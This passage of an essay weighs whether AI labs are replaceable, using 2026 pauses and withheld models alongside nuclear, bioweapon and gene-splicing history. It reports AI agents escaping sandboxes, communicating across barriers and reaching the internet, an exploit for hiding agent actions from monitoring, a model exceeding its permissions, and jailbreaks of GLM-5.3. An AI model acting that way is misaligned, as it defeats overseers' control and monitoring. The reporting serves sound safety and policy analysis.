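Few companies can build a leading model. Ho calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company that copies a finished recipe still has to find out which parts of it work. He concludes that greater efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, although he admits his evidence is limited. The newest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of processors.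 A million processors, with their cooling, draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Experienced researchers are scarce too, and the richest labs can outbid everyone else for them.

China's position is the hardest to interpret. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models are six and a half months behind, and the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. 80,000 Hours concludes that China could not keep up without American help, though someone could also infer from the short lag that chips hardly matter. Ho's account suggests that followers make up for missing chips by learning from the leader. In that case, the lag would grow if the leader stopped or the chips ran out, and whether "China will build it anyway"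 is true would depend partly on American policy. Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on chips.

How much time a developer can gain by stopping depends on how many others are able to replace it. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for strong models available in mid-June 2026. The top score rose by about 1.3 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and the last column converts each gap in score into time at that rate.

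| Company | Model | Score | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | About a week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | About 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | About 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | About 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | About 6.5 months |

Anthropic already had a model as good as OpenAI's best that month, so either company stopping alone would have changed little, and the weak form of the argument was close to true for each. If both had stopped, the next company would have needed about five months to catch up. If every American company had stopped, Chinese labs would have needed about six months, and perhaps twice that without American companies to follow.

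These figures are rough because the scores have margins of error of several points, companies may have had stronger unreleased models, and Kimi K3 arrived a month later. The general pattern is more reliable. One or two companies could replace a leader within weeks, and perhaps half a dozen within seven months. After that the number grows quickly, because older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched frontier performance within about a year. Stopping therefore gains time if no one has yet built a capability, and much less time once someone has.

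Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai and its chief scientist, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. According to Ho, it could widen further even if China's share of the chips stayed the same, because the leading companies can use more copies of the best AI to speed up their own research. If a leader kept its strongest model to itself, followers could not use the model's outputs or its help. A rival's past speed in catching up would then be a poor guide to how soon it could take the leader's place.

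## What happened when AI labs held back

The gaps between companies show how fast rivals catch up with a leader that keeps working. Several labs have held something back, and what their rivals did next comes closer to testing the replaceability argument. A rival may build or release what the lab withheld, or it may hold back too. If it only does what it had already planned, the episode isn't evidence of how rivals respond to restraint.

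Most of these labs withheld a finished model from the public. That limits misuse, but the model still exists, and its developer can learn from it and build on it. Someone who fears losing control of AI would want labs to delay training, and no frontier lab announced such a delay until the summer of 2026.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published the other three in May, August and November, holding back the largest for nearly nine months. OpenAI gave up very little by waiting, since it had no product to sell at the time.

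OpenAI admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped that few of them would publish a copy at first, which would leave time to discuss the dangers. On 20 August it reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, young researchers from Brown University, published one that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They defended the release by arguing that their replication was not unique and that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

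So Gokaslan and Cohen appealed to replaceability, and they had a point. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in full. If the pair had kept theirs private, the public would have had something comparable about three weeks later. But the groups that had kept quiet until then show that those able to replace OpenAI were not always willing to.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 model and would publish it on 1 July. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He explained that he still doubted GPT-2 was dangerous, but had come to think that somebody would eventually build a model that was, and that labs would need a habit of holding back by then. He thought that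 undercutting the first lab to hold back would discourage others from doing the same.

Leahy's copy was much weaker than the original, so publishing it might have done little harm. His restraint also had limits, since the next year he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build open alternatives to GPT-3. Still, he could have released a model in OpenAI's place and declined because he thought his refusal would affect what other people did later. OpenAI also reported that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, had adopted staged releases like its own.

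The GPT-2 case therefore includes both a replica that filled the gap and a decision to match OpenAI's restraint. It is little help in judging whether others would have invented the model without OpenAI, because OpenAI had published its method and the replicators mostly needed computing power. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which made its caution look unnecessary and later warnings easier to dismiss. Tech Trenches puts GPT-2 near the start of a list of times AI companies raised an alarm about their own products, and notes that Amodei led the research team that built it.

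### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and won the customers who might have gone to Anthropic. Amodei has since said that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

Commercially, this was a simple case of a rival filling the gap. But Anthropic had also wanted to avoid speeding up the field. If it had released a chatbot in the summer of 2022, it might have set off the rush that ChatGPT later started, so its restraint may have delayed the race by three to six months. Nobody can know whether an early Claude would have caused as much excitement.

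Although Anthropic kept the model private, it may also have hurried a rival's launch. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, OpenAI was racing against a product that Anthropic had decided not to launch. Anthropic said almost nothing publicly about its decision until March 2023, so its restraint could do little to reassure anyone.

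### Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a lab withholding a model. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them with little human help. It offered the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair the flaws before criminals had similar tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse. Amodei said the delay lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

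OpenAI caught up a little over two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, when it released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April. AISI had found that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts. At the end of April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to show whether one model is better at the task.

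OpenAI can't have copied Mythos in two weeks, so it must have been building a comparable model already. Of the episodes here, this one best supports premises 1 and 2, that others would build the system and would do so almost as soon. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos, the world would probably have had a model about as good at hacking that same spring. But the episode is evidence only about these two companies in that month.

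Holding Mythos back may still have achieved something. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. A criminal would prefer a model they could download and alter, and the first one of comparable strength was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on a set of weaknesses in Chrome's software, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

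Defenders had about four months between the announcement of Mythos and the launch of an open-weight model that matched it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic write that Glasswing's partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic has an interest in both findings, and the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many the software's owners repaired in time. Defenders also didn't have Mythos entirely to themselves, since Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group got access on the day of its announcement. Even so, four months of repairs was a real benefit of withholding Mythos, although a rival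 had matched it within weeks.

Other companies then did something similar. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an earlier model with fewer restrictions on security work, only to vetted defenders. In September it gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. The delay was short, and one month later CAISI was already assessing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model.

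This is the best available evidence that rivals can match restraint, and Z.ai's part in it suggests that Chinese companies can too. But each company had built something dangerous in the same way, and each had customers, lawyers and a government to consider, so each might have restricted access without Anthropic's example. OpenAI may also have responded quickly to win the same security customers.

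Constantin reports that Amodei thinks the race to the top works only for a company at the frontier. Mythos fits that view in one respect, because only a lab that has a dangerous model can withhold one. But it also shows that a company can influence its rivals' release policies while giving up part of its lead, so influence does not require maximum speed.

### OpenAI's August pause

In the summer of 2026 labs began to hold back training as well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case.

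On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, after the model has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

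The pause didn't last long enough for rivals to build anything in response. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and began offering GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the pause may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. But the article also notes that OpenAI had said all along that it would eventually release Astra, so the company was deciding how to release the model safely and never offered to let a rival go first.

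Anthropic also held back, though it is unclear whether it was following the other company. In a post of 31 August, it said that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Because both companies had a similar scare that summer, each might have stopped regardless of what the other did.

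Meanwhile xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Such models take months to prepare, so all three were in development before OpenAI announced anything.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This wider pause covered training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October.

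OpenAI used the time to set teams of AI agents to try to escape its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration, which they used to escape from isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across the barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the flaws and told the maintainers of the software, which other companies also use. One flaw was in Brotli, a common data compression tool, and attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on affected systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

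By September 2026, OpenAI knew how to use a pause, so the usual objection to pausing early, that nobody would know what to do with the time, did not apply. It found serious weaknesses in eleven days, though that may not have been long enough to remove them all. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

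Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause. Anthropic must have been preparing the model for months, and five days before the launch nobody outside OpenAI knew that a pause was coming, so the timing is not good evidence that Anthropic was exploiting OpenAI's restraint.

### A shelved model and a restricted one

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Safety was the stated reason, but an agent that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell, so a company with no concern for safety might have delayed it too. Rivals would also gain nothing by rushing out a model with the same fault.

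Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, and at first gave access only to a restricted group. Google may have been copying Anthropic and OpenAI, or running a normal staged launch that began with its largest customers, and outsiders can't tell whether the restriction was a safety measure. It did not mean Google was slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic commentary on Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

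OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra during these weeks. Google's releases filled some of the commercial gap, whether or not Google intended to fill it. But gaining customers for Gemini did not bring Google closer to building the particular model OpenAI had withheld.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a lab postponing the creation of a model. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its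 alignment. The absence of a triggering incident removes one of the confounds in OpenAI's case, although Anthropic had had incidents of its own that summer.

Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying its model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving the models to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were following. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up separate, tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The scale of this work suggests that the six-week delay was not just for show.

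Much other work continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted smaller research continues and will make up for part of the delay, though by no means all. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, then put new general releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. It also then began to bar each newly trained frontier model from capabilities research for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from everyone.

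Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also notes that Anthropic had an internal model somewhat stronger than the one it released. METR estimated that this model made the company's AI research about 1.9 times as fast. Six weeks lost at that speed equals about eleven weeks at the old speed, but the researchers who kept working also had more help, so they could make up more of the loss.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and was turning to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. Better evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and because a false statement there would carry legal risk, even Tech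 Trenches accepts that something really was delayed. The prospectus can't show how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway.

As of early December, neither OpenAI nor Google had announced a matching delay. OpenAI answered the same day with proposals for the whole industry, but UA.News points out that the proposals don't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Anthropic's delay will end in January at the earliest, and Amodei says the company will extend it if the security and alignment work isn't good enough by then.

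### Reading the dates

Here are the main episodes of 2026 beside what rivals released at the time:

| Period | What the lab held back | Releases by rivals | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models | OpenAI: GPT-5.5, 23 April | General release in June |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest run for longer | xAI: Grok 4.6, 12 August. Z.ai: GLM-5.3, mid-August | Largest run restarted 28 August |
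| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September. Google: Gemini 4 Argon, restricted, 30 September | Training resumed 1 October |
| October | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Google: first of four Gemini 4 models, mid-October | October release dropped |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Google: Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | January at the earliest |

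A rival released a model around the time of every pause, but four or five companies launch models throughout the year, so the same would be true of almost any two-week period. Showing that a rival exploited a pause would require evidence that it brought a release forward or expanded a training run because of the pause, which dates alone can't provide.

The pauses were also too short to show up in the usual measurements. At the rate Epoch AI's top score was rising in the spring of 2026, OpenAI would have gained about one point less if all its progress had stopped during its two pauses, which totaled 25 days. Anthropic would gain less than two points less over its six weeks. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the index would look much the same whether rivals had surged ahead or waited.

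Several things pushed all the labs towards caution at once. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed the whole industry, and Anthropic and OpenAI both had to explain escapes of their own. The Business Times reports that the Democrats' sweeping midterm victories in November and growing public concern had made safety laws more likely. A company that slowed down that month may therefore have been preparing for rules it expected anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the six weeks would end close to the day the new Congress was seated and suspected a feint, though the timing is equally consistent with the work taking six weeks.

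Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, offered a more interesting explanation for Anthropic's timing. He thinks the American labs had made it harder for Chinese companies to train on their models' answers and had begun to pull ahead, while OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its safety problems. If so, Anthropic slowed down when it had little to lose by doing so. This is speculation, and the two OpenAI pauses come to less than four weeks, not six. But it fits the stag hunt, in which a lab has reason to hold back when it sees its rival holding back, whatever the rival's motive.

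### Who followed and who gained

Rivals have been quickest to match measures that don't slow them down. Altman matched Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators within a day, and within months other labs also restricted access to dangerous hacking abilities. No lab has yet publicly delayed training to match a rival's delay.

There is some evidence that restraint loses business. Amodei says that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this as a selling point against it. He has a reason to emphasise his company's sacrifices, but the claim is plausible because salespeople commonly point out a rival product's drawbacks. It means that rivals directly exploit some forms of restraint, at least where customers notice the inconvenience and not the danger.

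The largest gain may have come from the stock market. In September, OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the biggest initial public offering in history. It had filed its confidential papers in June, before any of the pauses, so it wasn't reacting to OpenAI. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to wait. Still, the listing gave Anthropic money for a great many chips, and OpenAI gave up the chance to raise money the same way that year.

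Investors didn't initially punish Anthropic for its own delay. Its shares rose by more than 10 percent on 30 November. They had fallen the week before, and Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise, if any, came from Amodei's essay. But investors bought the shares even though the company had warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress and reduce its revenue.

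Rivals also can't match restraint they haven't heard about. OpenAI announced on 23 October that its September pause had ended three weeks earlier. Anthropic first disclosed its delay among the risk factors in a share prospectus. Five weeks later, Amodei presented it as an example to the industry, but by then much of the six weeks had passed. A competitor that wanted to join in would have had to read the prospectus closely, guess what the delay covered and trust a date that no outsider could check.

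## The same argument about bombs, bioweapons and coal

Outsiders can't yet check what Google or Z.ai would have done if OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped for good, but they can check some older cases using opened archives, participants' memoirs and economists' studies of how markets respond. People said "others will do it" about the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, germ weapons and coal. Biologists could have said it about gene splicing in 1974, but they mostly didn't.

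### An appeal for secrecy in 1939

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had feared such a weapon for over five years. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately and publish nothing that could help Hitler. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how close he came to succeeding.

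On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong team in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, sent Joliot a letter that mentioned his own work on fission but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

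Szilard then widened his campaign. Fermi had first answered him with "Nuts!", but he agreed to accept a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Authors would still submit papers, to establish who had made a discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. The main holdout was the French. Joliot's team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and then that Joliot thought they should publish.

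Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. But much of their reasoning was about other people. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep such an unprecedented pact, which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected copies of the private papers to reach Germany anyway. They had probably also seen a news report that wrongly credited an American group with already announcing their discovery.

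Joliot and Fermi both believed that scientists everywhere were working hard on the question. Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment at the time, and it soon offered to wait. The French group was therefore close to pivotal, though it thought it was replaceable.

Joliot's team published again on 22 April, estimating that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results led to official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

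Joliot might not have gained much time by agreeing. Physicists knew about fission, and a good laboratory could have repeated his experiment. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Still, the plan protected Joliot's claim to the discovery, and even a few months' delay in Germany would have been valuable that spring.

### What secrecy achieved later

Szilard had more success in 1940. A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured graphite, a form of carbon, and found that it absorbed hardly any, so it would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep it secret.

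Later that year German scientists measured the same thing and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Other historians think the German error mattered less, because another German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement and the army thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

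In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published research that was an important step towards plutonium, without seeing its connection to bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks physicists were censoring all American fission research, with no government involvement and long before the United States entered the war. As German troops pursued what remained of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, one of the country's leading physicists, admitted that he would have opposed such censorship six months earlier.

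Breit also reduced what physicists lost by withholding their papers. He expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Szilard had proposed extra pay for young physicists who were not yet well known. AI companies have no similar arrangement for a competitor that loses customers by pausing.

The atomic bomb is a better precedent for withholding information about AI than for refusing to work on it. Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning how to build a bomb, but he also helped to start the American project. An AI lab that keeps its training methods secret is doing something similar, and it can keep building as fast as before. Secrecy would also be harder for the lab than it was for Breit, who had to persuade only a few editors. The lab's staff can change jobs, hackers can steal its methods, and customers can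 train models on its answers.

### A rival that had given up

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, also saw in 1939 that fission might lead to a bomb. According to The Independent, he later recalled fearing that "someone would put the idea into practice", though it did not occur to him that he would do so himself. He joined the American-led Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one.

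Germany was not building a bomb by then. In 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb could not come in time to affect the war, and the remaining scientists concentrated on a reactor, which they never got to work. The Allies' fear had been reasonable, because German scientists had discovered fission, Germany still had some of the best physicists in the world, and the Allies could not tell how far their work had gotten. But the rival that justified the Manhattan Project had dropped out about three years before the project succeeded.

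Rotblat began to doubt his reasons for being at Los Alamos before he knew that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, quotes him as saying that he stayed because he could not be sure they would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Many of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and in *Rotblat Account* he tries to explain why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat also reports that General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Once Germany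 was no longer a rival, people found other reasons to continue, much as OpenAI's founders later found new rivals to fear.

Rotblat's departure did not visibly delay the bomb, which was ready seven months later. He was one physicist among thousands of staff and could be replaced, as the weak form of the argument would predict. He also had no chance to set an example, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The chief had a file accusing him of spying, and made this demand although Rotblat showed that the file was worthless. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

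The project as a whole was much harder to replace. No other country was close to having a bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes it as a "Sovietized" copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, built with the help of spies. Without an American design to copy, Soviet scientists would probably have needed longer than four years, so someone else would have built the bomb eventually, but with a significant delay.

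Wartime Germany is a poor model for a competing AI company in one important respect. The Allies could not have negotiated a joint halt with Hitler, and losing to him would have been a disaster. A lab that uses the comparison has to show that losing to its rivals would be as disastrous and that a halt would be as hard to negotiate.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet test began a debate in Washington about whether to develop a much more powerful weapon, which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, though they gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

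Six of them wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other nations to join in a pledge not to proceed, which was close to a conditional pause. They argued that the United States could probably detect another country's test from a distance, even without inspectors.

To the objection that the Russians might build the bomb anyway, the majority replied that an American effort "will not prove a deterrent to them", and that the United States could retaliate for any attack with its large stock of atomic bombs. They were prepared to accept premise 1, that others would build the weapon, but denied that having it first would give the United States anything it needed.

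President Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), supporters of the new bomb had prevailed by arguing, without evidence, that the Soviet Union might well be ahead. The United States knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until a test in August 1953, and assumed that Soviet scientists were working as hard as they could.

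Those scientists were indeed working on it. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates* (1996), writes that one Soviet team had studied the problem since 1946 and another, which included Andrei Sakharov, since 1948. Premise 1 was therefore true. But the record also shows that each side's work hurried the other:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 to 1949 | Early research | Intelligence about the American research prompts the first studies |
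| January to February 1950 | Truman orders development | Leaders meet within four days, and on 26 February set targets for 1952 and 1954 |
| November to December 1952 | First test of a full hydrogen bomb design, in an 80-ton device | Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the programme, demands "every effort" |
| August 1953 | | Test of the "layer cake", a more limited design, at 400 kilotons |
| March to April 1954 | Another very large test | Designers discover how to build a full hydrogen bomb |
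| November 1955 | | First test of one, at 1.6 megatons |

The 1954 discovery resembles what happened with OpenAI's reasoning models, when rivals learned that an approach worked but not how. Goncharov says the American explosion that March finally made it clear that an effective design existed, and that it could not be either of the two the Soviet teams had been developing. The teams found such a design within weeks.

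It is less clear how long Soviet scientists would have needed without that hint. They had started looking for a design of this kind in 1952, and Wellerstein and Geist think that the layer cake helped lead them to it. Holloway reports that they learned nothing of interest from the American test of 1952. Spies helped less than many Americans believed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union early American ideas that turned out to be wrong, and Soviet scientists worked on a version of them without success until early 1954.

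If the United States had held back, the Soviet Union would probably still have built the bomb, but it might have taken years longer. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on in either case. His testimony is strong because he knew the programme, though he was not among the leaders who would have decided. Truman never put Fermi and Rabi's proposal to Moscow, so nobody knows how Moscow would have answered.

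Even if Sakharov was right, the danger to the United States was limited. In 1952 it had tested a 500-kiloton pure-fission bomb, slightly more powerful than the layer cake the Soviets tested the following year. A country with enough atomic bombs to destroy its enemy could safely be second to build the hydrogen bomb. Being second might not be safe for an AI lab or government if the first superintelligence could disarm everybody else. A pledge like Fermi and Rabi's would also be harder to enforce for AI, because training a system produces no fallout for other countries to detect.

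### A germ weapons programme that went on in secret

The best historical support for premise 1 comes from biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them but included no system of inspection.

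The Soviet Union broke the ban and expanded its programme. During the 1970s it built a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, Biopreparat, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the work only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

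The Soviet Union carried on after the United States had stopped, and even after promising to stop too. But this isn't a clean test of how a rival responds to restraint, because many Soviet scientists didn't believe the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he was convinced that the Americans were still making germ weapons in secret until he toured their old sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the United States encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports through double agents. If he is right, one part of the American government was undermining the example that another part was trying to set.

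It is also unclear whether giving up germ weapons harmed the United States. Nixon's advisers thought that these weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that developing them would mainly show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union is not known to have used its germ weapons in war. An American programme would not obviously have restrained the Soviets, and might have had an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. In a major war, however, the United States might have regretted its choice, and it was partly luck that no such war came.

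Giving up AI would be much more expensive than giving up biological weapons was. The programme Nixon ended had no paying customers or investors, and his generals had never relied on it much. Cheating would be harder to hide in AI at present, because a secret germ laboratory can fit inside an ordinary pharmaceutical factory, while a large data centre is too big to hide that way.

### Gene splicing

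The most successful example of restraint began with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. In 1971 he planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

By 1974 it had become much easier to combine DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. That July, Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until the dangers were better understood. The main ones would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were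 stricter for riskier experiments.

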